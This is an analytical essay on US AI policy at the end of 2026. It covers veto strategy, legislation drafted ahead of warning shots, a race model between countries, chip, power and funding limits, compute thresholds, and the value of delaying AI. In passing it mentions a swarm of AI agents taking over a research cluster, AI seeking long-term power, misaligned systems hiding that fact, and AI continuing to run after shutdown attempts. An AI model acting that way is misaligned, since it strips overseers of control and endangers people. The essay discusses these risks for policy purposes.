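Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, because several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, already want action on AI. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans to defy a president of their own party. He doubts they would do this for a strong bill at today's level of concern.

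Democrats might not all vote together either. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) notes that the party could lose dozens of votes and still pass a bill through the House. To override a veto, though, it would need another Republican for every Democrat it lost. If 20 Democrats defected, about three in ten House Republicans would have to vote for the override.

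In January Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a compromise, since vetoing something both parties had agreed on would embarrass Vice President JD Vance before his expected run for president. That looks less likely now that Trump has spent a year promoting self-policing by AI companies and resisting anything that might slow them. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. He has since said that he might work with Democrats on healthcare, but that working with Chuck Schumer as Senate majority leader would be very hard. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December.

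Trump opposes binding rules, but his officials have still controlled AI when they saw a security threat. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of the technology whatever anyone advises, and worries that intelligence agencies and political appointees could end up running it. If he is right and Congress fails to act, officials could use the political opportunity to impose secret restrictions that do little to make models safer.

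AI companies and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates), has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its Democratic arm intervened in 15 primaries and spent millions against Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to a rival group that supports regulation. These figures come from The New Republic.

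The super PACs that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Leicht had predicted months earlier that Bores would probably lose because of the crowded field alone. Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed Representative Josh Gottheimer, who is now pushing for mandatory government reviews of AI models. The threat of spending in a primary can still work even if the super PACs don't win many races, because politicians may avoid the subject of AI so that they aren't targeted. Such cases leave no record, so it is hard to know how common they are.

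Public attention may fade before Congress finishes legislating. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an academic study of several countries, tested political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages changed which policies people preferred but made them less willing to take political action. The study was about jobs, so fear of losing control of AI may affect people differently. Still, it suggests that people who tell pollsters they want regulation may not campaign for it.

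Congress might also pass a minor bill and consider the matter closed. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* raised this possibility about a bill on children's use of chatbots, which could let politicians say they had acted while leaving harder questions unresolved. Committees can also use up time. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from them.

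### Getting round a veto

Wiblin describes four things Congress can do even if Trump vetoes every strong bill. One is to pass measures with enough support to override a veto. He thinks China can probably steal the weights of American models and almost nobody in Congress likes this, so Congress could require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. Stricter chip export controls probably have a large enough majority too. Whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress and kill switches might as well, though he is less sure.

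Congress could also attach AI measures to bills the government can't do without, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin's main candidate is proper funding for CAISI. He says these bills are hard to veto, but Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within ten days, with more than 80% of the votes in the Senate. This precedent is encouraging for a small measure inside a popular bill, but less so for a controversial one, because party leaders might remove it to protect the rest of the bill.

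The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI differ sharply from its own. Democrats can do this alone, since nominations need only a simple majority. Wiblin considers this the least important of his four routes.

Finally, committees can make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin would ask OpenAI for a full account of how a swarm of AI agents took over one of its research clusters, and Anthropic for its evidence that further recursive self-improvement is safe. He would ask every leading company what it is training now and whether it has withheld any embarrassing safety results. None of this needs the president's signature, though a committee can't order anyone to stop training. The answers could give Congress the detailed knowledge it needs to write better laws.

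That is why Wiblin thinks the four routes aren't enough. He wants development to slow down while models are around human level. Without that slowdown, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that are misaligned and can hide it. The measures that can survive a veto would make development more secure and more visible, but would do little to slow it. He hopes California will act in the meantime. Democrats will also have full control of six more state governments, and the president can't veto state laws, although his administration has tried to discourage them.

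His pessimism depends heavily on short timelines. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, about 2.1 years from December 2026. Under the simple formula used earlier for lead times, Kokotajlo's April forecast implies a 40% chance that an automated coder won't have arrived by then, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast implies a 94% chance that AGI won't have. Someone who accepts the second forecast can treat the veto as a delay and spend two years funding CAISI and holding hearings. Under the first, a law that has to wait for the next president will probably pass after an automated coder arrives, and take effect later still.

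### Drafting for the next warning shot

Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or finding the votes to override him, will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. It could be a similar attack that cuts off services ordinary people use, or one in which the AI plainly seeks long-term power. The worst cases he imagines are AI disabling critical infrastructure or causing a pandemic. He argues that if politicians will soon be 10 or 100 times as willing to act as they are today, many people should be drafting excellent bills now, while they can still think carefully.

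The gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act are a good argument for this. The Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too little time to write a thorough law.

Suppose a month spent drafting a bill now would do ten times as much good as a month of lobbying if a warning shot comes, and no good otherwise. Drafting is then the better use of the month if there is more than a 10% chance that the warning shot comes while there is still time to act. If drafting would do 100 times as much good, the chance only has to be above 1%. But a tenfold rise in willingness to act doesn't make each bill ten times as valuable, because many people will send Congress proposals after a warning shot, and a careful draft may lose to a simpler one with more famous supporters.

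Wiblin expects political changes that could make today's drafts a poor fit. Current bills try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible, but after a bad enough disaster the public might want interference for its own sake. Most of the legislators involved would know little about AI, and they would need a message voters could understand. He expects that message to be "ban superintelligence". Supporters of a ban are already preparing for this. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent one, and a new group called Irreplaceable has launched a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to WPXI. People who favour something between a ban and the current bills have more drafting to do.

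Leicht's earlier essay *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* gives reasons for doubt. He agreed that attention would soar as AI became more powerful, but expected this to happen after companies had widely deployed human-level AI, when layoffs and international tension could make sensible policy harder. By then people would be raising alarms about every kind of problem at once, and a shock might come too late for governments to build the ability to respond. He therefore thought specific policies for superintelligence were premature, and preferred to strengthen the institutions that would have to choose them. Leicht was writing before the Hugging Face attack, which drew political attention earlier than he had expected. His point about institutions still holds, because an emergency law does little if the agency responsible for enforcing it lacks the staff.

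### A race that warning shots don't stop

The case for preparing assumes that a frightened government will want to slow down. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses game theory to argue that this may not happen if it is racing another country. His model has two countries, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy AGI. (He expects AGI to give its owner dominance over everyone else, so the milestone is at least as demanding as transformative AI.)

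In his model, *V* is the value of an AGI that works as intended, *π* is the chance that it does, *D* is the cost of a catastrophe if it doesn't, *I* is the cost of building it, and *S* is the share of the benefits that goes to the country that comes second. The country that deploys first can expect:

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

The other country can expect:

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Both suffer equally from a catastrophe, so when one subtracts the second line from the first, the catastrophe disappears:

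$$L - F = (1-2S)\pi V - I$$

The advantage of going first doesn't depend on *D*, so even if a warning shot convinces both governments that a catastrophe would be far worse than they had thought, each still prefers to deploy before the other. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

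As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100, building it costs 10 and has a 50% chance of working, and the loser gets nothing. The first two columns of results follow Tan's formulas. The last column adds a case his comparison leaves out, in which both countries wait until the chance of success is 90% and then have an equal chance of being first.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Deploy first now | Let the rival deploy now | Both wait |
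|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | −60 |

Deploying first beats coming second by 40 in both rows, so the warning shot gives neither country a reason to stop alone. But it raises the advantage of both waiting over deploying first from 80 to 400, which gives the two countries a much stronger reason to make a deal.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country holds back, the other will deploy just as soon and just as dangerously. He says that more time for safety research raises the chance of success, but a country that waits alone gets no benefit because its rival doesn't wait. If holding back made the rival more likely to do the same, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

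Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be. The Hugging Face attack was at least as much evidence of how likely one is. If it cut the estimated chance of success from 50% to 25%, the advantage of going first would fall from 40 to 15. That wouldn't end the race, and if the prize were thousands of times the cost of building the AI, almost no loss of confidence would end it. But showing that a warning shot wouldn't end the race is weaker than showing that it would have no effect.

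They could also make things worse. Suppose each country thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of working and its rival's only 40%. Each then has an extra reason to go first, which is to stop the other's more dangerous system. This reason gets stronger as governments become more afraid of a catastrophe, so they race faster. With a 10-point difference in risk, it is worth 20 if they count a catastrophe as a loss of 200, and 100 if they count it as a loss of 1,000.

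Tan allows that a severe enough warning shot could help if governments responded by changing the incentives, such as by making developers liable for a catastrophe or agreeing to share the benefits. If the loser were guaranteed half of the benefits, going first would bring no advantage. Verification would help while the rival was clearly years from AGI, because the leader could safely take its time. It could backfire near the end of the race, when a country that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system.

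This is a model of two governments, so it doesn't rule out a warning shot getting a bill through Congress. A federal law would bind every American developer at once, so none would have to fear that complying would make it lose to a domestic rival. The fear of losing to China would remain. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering, though Singer thinks Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. If it did, each country would want proof that the other was really holding back, and Leicht and Singer say the science of providing that proof is nascent. Researchers would need to develop much of it before the next warning shot, because the few weeks of alarm afterwards won't be long enough.

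## Do shortages of chips, power and money leave more time or more control?

Developers need chips, electricity and money to train frontier models, and a shortage of any of them could slow AI down even without a treaty between the US and China. A shortage could also make AI easier to govern, because officials can restrict physical inputs by refusing export licences or building permits, which they can't do with ideas. But more time and more control don't always come together. An unplanned memory shortage may give everyone more time without giving governments any new powers. An export rule can determine who gets chips and still not slow the leading developer.

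### Chips and memory

Anthropic has told investors that it is short of computing power, not customers. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, it expected future demand for AI to exceed supply and to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic has a reason to say this, since it wants investors to pay for more chips, but its accounts support the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so capacity ordered in December 2026 may not be running until 2028.

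Few companies can relieve the shortage. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. New factories would help, but they take years to build and equip.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024), the research institute Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. It estimated that there would be enough chips for about 9×10^29 operations, after accounting for limits on memory and on the packaging that joins it to the processor, but only enough electricity for about 2×10^29. A run of that smaller size would still use some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and reaching it by 2030 would mean training compute growing roughly fourfold a year.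 Epoch therefore did not expect power shortages to stop the trend this decade. It was estimating what is physically feasible, though, and such a run would cost far more than any company had spent on one.

### Electricity

Texas shows how hard it is to tell how scarce electricity is. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large loads, nearly all of them data centres, to the state's main grid. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. But *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the head of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Some developers file several requests for what may become one project.

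Analysts at Modo Energy count about 25 gigawatts of projects under construction in Texas and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits, as Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. Together they make up about 6% of the queue. Even so, the projects under construction would need about 40 times as much power as the first six buildings of the Stargate campus in Abilene, one of the country's best-known AI sites. Epoch puts those buildings at 618 megawatts.

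Developers who can't get a grid connection have other options. Chevron is building a plant for Microsoft that won't use the Texas grid. Others can move their projects to another region, as one Modo analyst expects smaller cloud companies to do. Federal policy may help too. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting, though it would also protect households from paying for data centres' power, according to Crowell & Moring.

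Power shortages can delay a particular data center campus. Anthropic lists late power connections among its risks, along with lawsuits and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The evidence that power shortages will slow the whole industry before 2030 is much weaker.

### Money

Leading developers can still raise money. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price that day, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic hardly needed the money, since it already had about $131 billion at the end of June (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

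Future compute bills will be harder to pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer to build, so developers have to commit the money earlier, when they know less about whether it will pay off.

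Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Much of his case concerns reinforcement learning, which he examined in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). In OpenAI's published charts, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised a model's score from roughly 33% to 66%, while giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, and that developers could scale it up only because they started from so little.

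The arithmetic supports him. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the bill. If it uses half, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. At that point, the developer must either find much more money or accept slower gains from reinforcement learning.

The slowdown hasn't shown up so far. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up over the past year, and Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that the company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This doesn't refute a forecast about 2027, but Ord's argument depends on the price of further progress soon exceeding budgets, and Anthropic's budget has just grown by about $79 billion.

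### How slower compute growth changes a forecast

A compute shortage delays AI by less than people might expect if algorithms keep improving. Suppose that compute grows *c* times a year, algorithms improve *a* times a year, and some milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. The number of years it takes is:

$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(c \times a)}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the milestone in about 2.6 years. If a shortage cuts compute growth to 2.5-fold a year, reaching the milestone takes about 3.4 years. The extra ten months or so would be enough for one of the faster policies in the earlier comparison of lead times, but not for another AI Act.

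If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the same shortage adds only about half a year. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, it would add about two months. People who think software is improving very fast therefore have little reason to count on a hardware shortage for more time.

But researchers discover better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. Algorithms improve as researchers use more compute for experiments, but new ideas get harder to find, so progress slows if the amount of experimentation stays constant. In the long run, algorithms improve at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing at a steady rate.

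If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's compute, the model reduces to one line:

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = k \times g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here *g* is a growth rate in doublings per year, and *k* is a constant that Whitfill and his colleagues estimate from OpenAI's history. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon, and a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

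In the example above, this makes the shortage much more important. When growth drops from 5 times a year to 2.5 times, the number of doublings a year falls by 43%, from 2.3 to 1.3. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, the milestone takes 4.5 years.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | No shortage | Shortage, algorithms unaffected | Shortage, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
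| 3 times | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

To test part of their theory, Whitfill and his colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used much the same algorithms throughout each family. If the theory is right, time horizon should rise with training compute along a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. After they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% once they corrected for some models being trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The fit is good, but it comes from two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the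 top.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slow period.

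The model assumes that research is limited by compute, not labour, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on roughly the same hardware. METR's study of Anthropic is some evidence against this assumption, because it attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI assistance. If extra labour can partly replace experiments, as in Cotra's formula, large numbers of AI systems doing research would make up for some of the missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and show in an appendix that their result still holds if growth in labour slows along with growth in compute. Such a slowdown is less plausible when AI does the work than it was when companies had to hire people, though AI systems also need chips to run on.

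The seven-year delay is therefore best read as an estimate for the case where fully automating AI research doesn't set off an acceleration. Someone who expects that acceleration in 2027 can't rely on a spending slowdown that starts in 2028.

### What governments can hold back

Scarce inputs give governments some control over AI because, as Miotti notes, chip suppliers are few and large data centres are easy to spot. The disputed sales to China show both how strong this control is and how easily politics can weaken it. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If each chip needed about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, roughly what Nvidia's H100 needs, together they would draw 1.3 gigawatts,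 about twice as much as the six buildings in Abilene.

None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200, so the decision on those chips can still be reversed. That won't be true once they arrive in China, because an export rule controls new sales, and chips that buyers already own keep working for years. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and renting them out remotely, which would close the gap that the interim rule of November addressed. Neither measure would stop China from making its own chips, and restrictions give it a stronger reason to try.

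In August Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until officials had audited them, and on 21 September he wrote to the state's environmental agency telling it to stop issuing permits too, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centres, according to two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's office said that it had approved no permits.

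Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, ending an eight-week permit pause more than three weeks before the audit was due (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

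Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. The legislative session runs until May 2027, so the moratorium could last several months. One investor takes her to mean that projects with permits can go ahead. If so, Modo's head of US research thinks developers in Texas should worry more about getting chips. A governor can stop approvals immediately, but Texas has so far used that power to deal with electricity prices, water and local planning, and has not made permits depend on showing that a model is safe.

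Local voters used the same kind of power in November, when they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later counted 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

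Most of the measures would be a poor way to slow AI. Some last only 180 days, and state law often protects approved projects. Many apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts. Those limits would block a campus like Abilene but allow a site with about 17,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in under three weeks at 40% of their maximum speed. A developer can also build in the next county. By making new sites harder to get, the limits make existing data centres more valuable, which may help the companies that built first.

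Still, a campaign that could turn local opposition into state or national rules would have much more influence over developers, because they can easily avoid a few dozen towns but would find it expensive to avoid Texas, Ohio and Virginia at once.

### How long the hold lasts

How soon a compute threshold stops working depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls *r* times a year, and a rule applies above one tenth of what that capability needs today, the rule stops covering it after:

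$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln r}$$

That is about 2.1 years if the need falls by a factor of 3 each year, 1.3 years if it falls by a factor of 6, and 0.6 years if it falls by a factor of 60. A stricter threshold, set at one hundredth of today's need, would only double those periods, while covering many more developers from the first day.

These differences matter for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. If the pause started at 10^25 operations of training compute, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the threshold would be below GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and which Epoch estimates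 took about 2×10^25 operations.

Such a threshold would continue to cover the largest training runs as long as developers keep using more compute, but it would gradually stop covering others who reproduce those developers' results with less. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, someone could reach it below the threshold in 2.1 years, 1.3 years or about seven months, depending on which rate is right.

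This has already happened with less dangerous models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. V3's size and training data imply that training it took about 3.3×10^24 operations, a sixth of GPT-4's total. At that rate, the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell nearly threefold a year. The true fall must have been steeper, because V3 was better than GPT-4. But one comparison between two companies is weak evidence about whether algorithms are now improving faster.

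Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but if algorithms improve threefold annually, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to about 10^23 in four years, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The rule would then cover universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to watch far more sites. The bill's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do, such as continue to operate after a person tries to shut it down. But officials can only test a model's abilities once it exists, whereas they can measure a company's chips before a training run begins. A law that used compute to decide whom to inspect and abilities to decide what to stop would stay effective longer than one that used compute for both.

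Controlling large data centres is most useful before anyone has trained and released a dangerous model, because the finished model can run on just a few chips.

### Can a company with non-cancellable contracts pause?

Developers' spending commitments can also work against policy. According to the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company uses the computing power. The total has since grown. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Published totals vary partly because only some include leases or optional purchases, and the 80% figure applies only to the September total.

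An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that these commitments, together with quarterly reports to shareholders, give the company a powerful incentive to avoid any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. It also warns that once pension funds hold the shares, millions of households will have a stake in preventing a slowdown. It proposes a federal licence that would let officials pause training or release despite any "take-or-pay" contract (one that charges the buyer regardless of use).

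But a take-or-pay contract obliges Anthropic only to pay for computing power, not to train models with it. Less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and it had more demand than it could meet. If it stopped training its next model, it could move much of its training compute to paying customers, and might earn more for a few months. But its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out, and many might later do so if a rival kept improving. A law that paused every developer at once would remove most of that threat, at least from other American companies.

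Stopping releases or withdrawing a model would be more expensive, since revenue would fall while the bills continued. But Anthropic's cash at the end of June plus the proceeds of its flotation come to about $211 billion. Even with no revenue, that would cover two years of its five largest compute deals at their estimated average cost, before other expenses. A six-month pause would therefore hurt shareholders, but the compute contracts wouldn't bankrupt the company.

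The commitments are also less rigid than they look. Anthropic can cancel most of its deals with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion according to the September draft, at 90 days' notice. In Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, the cloud economist Corey Quinn says the company will almost certainly renegotiate its ten-year deal with Amazon long before it ends. Google would probably be flexible as well, because it would lose more by forcing Anthropic to fail than by accepting a late payment. It expects to own about 13% of Anthropic and has promised to cover the company's $19 billion lease of a data centre in Kentucky if Anthropic becomes insolvent.

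So the contracts probably make a long pause harder and a short one only slightly harder. Their political effect may be larger than their legal one. Chipmakers, cloud companies and landlords expect to receive hundreds of billions of dollars, so each has a reason to oppose a law that would put that money at risk. Letting developers suspend payments during a mandatory pause wouldn't solve this, because the suppliers would then bear the loss and lobby even harder.

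On the day of the flotation, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said the company would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't pace development on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. The six-week delay to Anthropic's main training run, when it had already signed many of these contracts, is modest evidence for Amodei's claim, but it doesn't show what the company would do if pausing meant losing a year's lead.

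### If the money runs out

A funding collapse could come suddenly and would probably slow AI more than any law now before Congress. The Nasdaq index fell 5.3% in October, its worst month since March 2025, and rising interest rates have made investors wary of data-centre companies with large debts. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until next year at the earliest.

That wouldn't necessarily be good for safety. A developer with falling revenue and fixed compute bills has to cut other spending, and safety research is easy to cut because it rarely brings in money soon. Charities would have less to spend too. Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, so the value of those gifts depends on the share price.

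Money for safety can also disappear without slowing AI. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. That ended the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes that year.

If a collapse halved the speed of AI progress, reaching a given milestone would take twice as long, so total safety spending by then would fall only if annual safety budgets fell by more than half. This calculation understates the harm from cuts, because a team that has broken up can't simply resume its work when funding returns. The data centres would still be there, and their owners might rent them out cheaply, which would help outside researchers. But the data centres would also leave a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in AI progress when investors come back.

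## What is a delay of weeks, months or a year worth?

A delay to AI gives people longer to prepare for it and makes them wait longer for its benefits, whether the cause is a chip shortage, a law or a company's own decision. Waiting another year is worthwhile if:

$$\Delta p > \lambda(1-p) + c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the AI would cause a catastrophe if developers launched it today, and Δ*p* is how much a year of preparation would lower that chance. *λ* is the chance that, during that year, some other disaster happens that the AI would have prevented. The formula multiplies *λ* by 1 − *p* because this risk matters only if the AI would have turned out well. *c* is what people lose by waiting, such as a year's use of new medicines, as a share of the value of a good outcome.

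Suppose *p* is 20% and a year of safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. If *λ* is 0.1% and *c* is half a percentage point, waiting a year loses about 0.6 points but lowers *p* by 2, so it is worthwhile. Once *p* is down to 5%, cutting it by another tenth removes only 0.5 points, which is less than the loss, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

Researchers have to guess all four numbers. They disagree most about *c*, because it depends on whose benefits count.

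### If the survival of humanity is what counts

McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. McAleese's model and the others in this section use superintelligence, which is a more demanding milestone than transformative AI.

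He compared this gain with two kinds of risk. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to them. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put these at about 0.003% a year in total, some 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of alignment work. Step risks come with a particular change, such as the launch of a new technology. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies add up to about 8% over a century, or 0.08% a year if spread evenly, which is still much smaller than the gain from waiting.

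But the risks from other new technologies may not be spread evenly over time. If a cheap way to make a lethal virus is about to appear, and only an aligned superintelligence could defend against it, the next year of delay could carry a risk far above 0.08%. McAleese's estimate that alignment research removes one point of risk a year is also weak, since it follows from guesses that the risk started at 50% and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He argued that an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough. That holds for a comparison with the risks from asteroids and nuclear war, but if the true figure is a tenth of a point a year, the gain from delay is about the same size as the risk from other new technologies.

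Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) assumes instead that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, so progress slows as the risk falls. Binder ignores the benefits forgone and asks only when to launch so that humanity has the best chance of surviving. If *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best time is when it has fallen to:

$$p^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}$$

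If the risk of AI wiping out humanity shrinks by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, humanity should launch the AI when its risk falls to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes almost 40 years. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of a few per cent could so easily be rational.

A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, and thinks superintelligence would protect it, then by the same formula its best choice is to launch once the risk from launching falls to about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait. In the model, the government would have launched anyway once the risk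 fell to 9%, so the technique does harm only if something like a treaty would have prevented the launch in the meantime.

### If only people alive today count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than 100 trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a decade's delay would lose only a tiny share of all potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

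Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and gets a very different answer. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now would then be better than never launching if the chance that AI kills everyone is at most 97%, because even 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

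The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. When Bostrom includes it, the best delay depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait about nine years. If it falls by half each year, four years is enough. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait.

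Bostrom's formula is close to Binder's, but it uses the death rate of individuals instead of humanity's risk of extinction. The table assumes the AI risk falls by 10% a year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when AI risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's, with Binder's figures | 0.1% | 1% |
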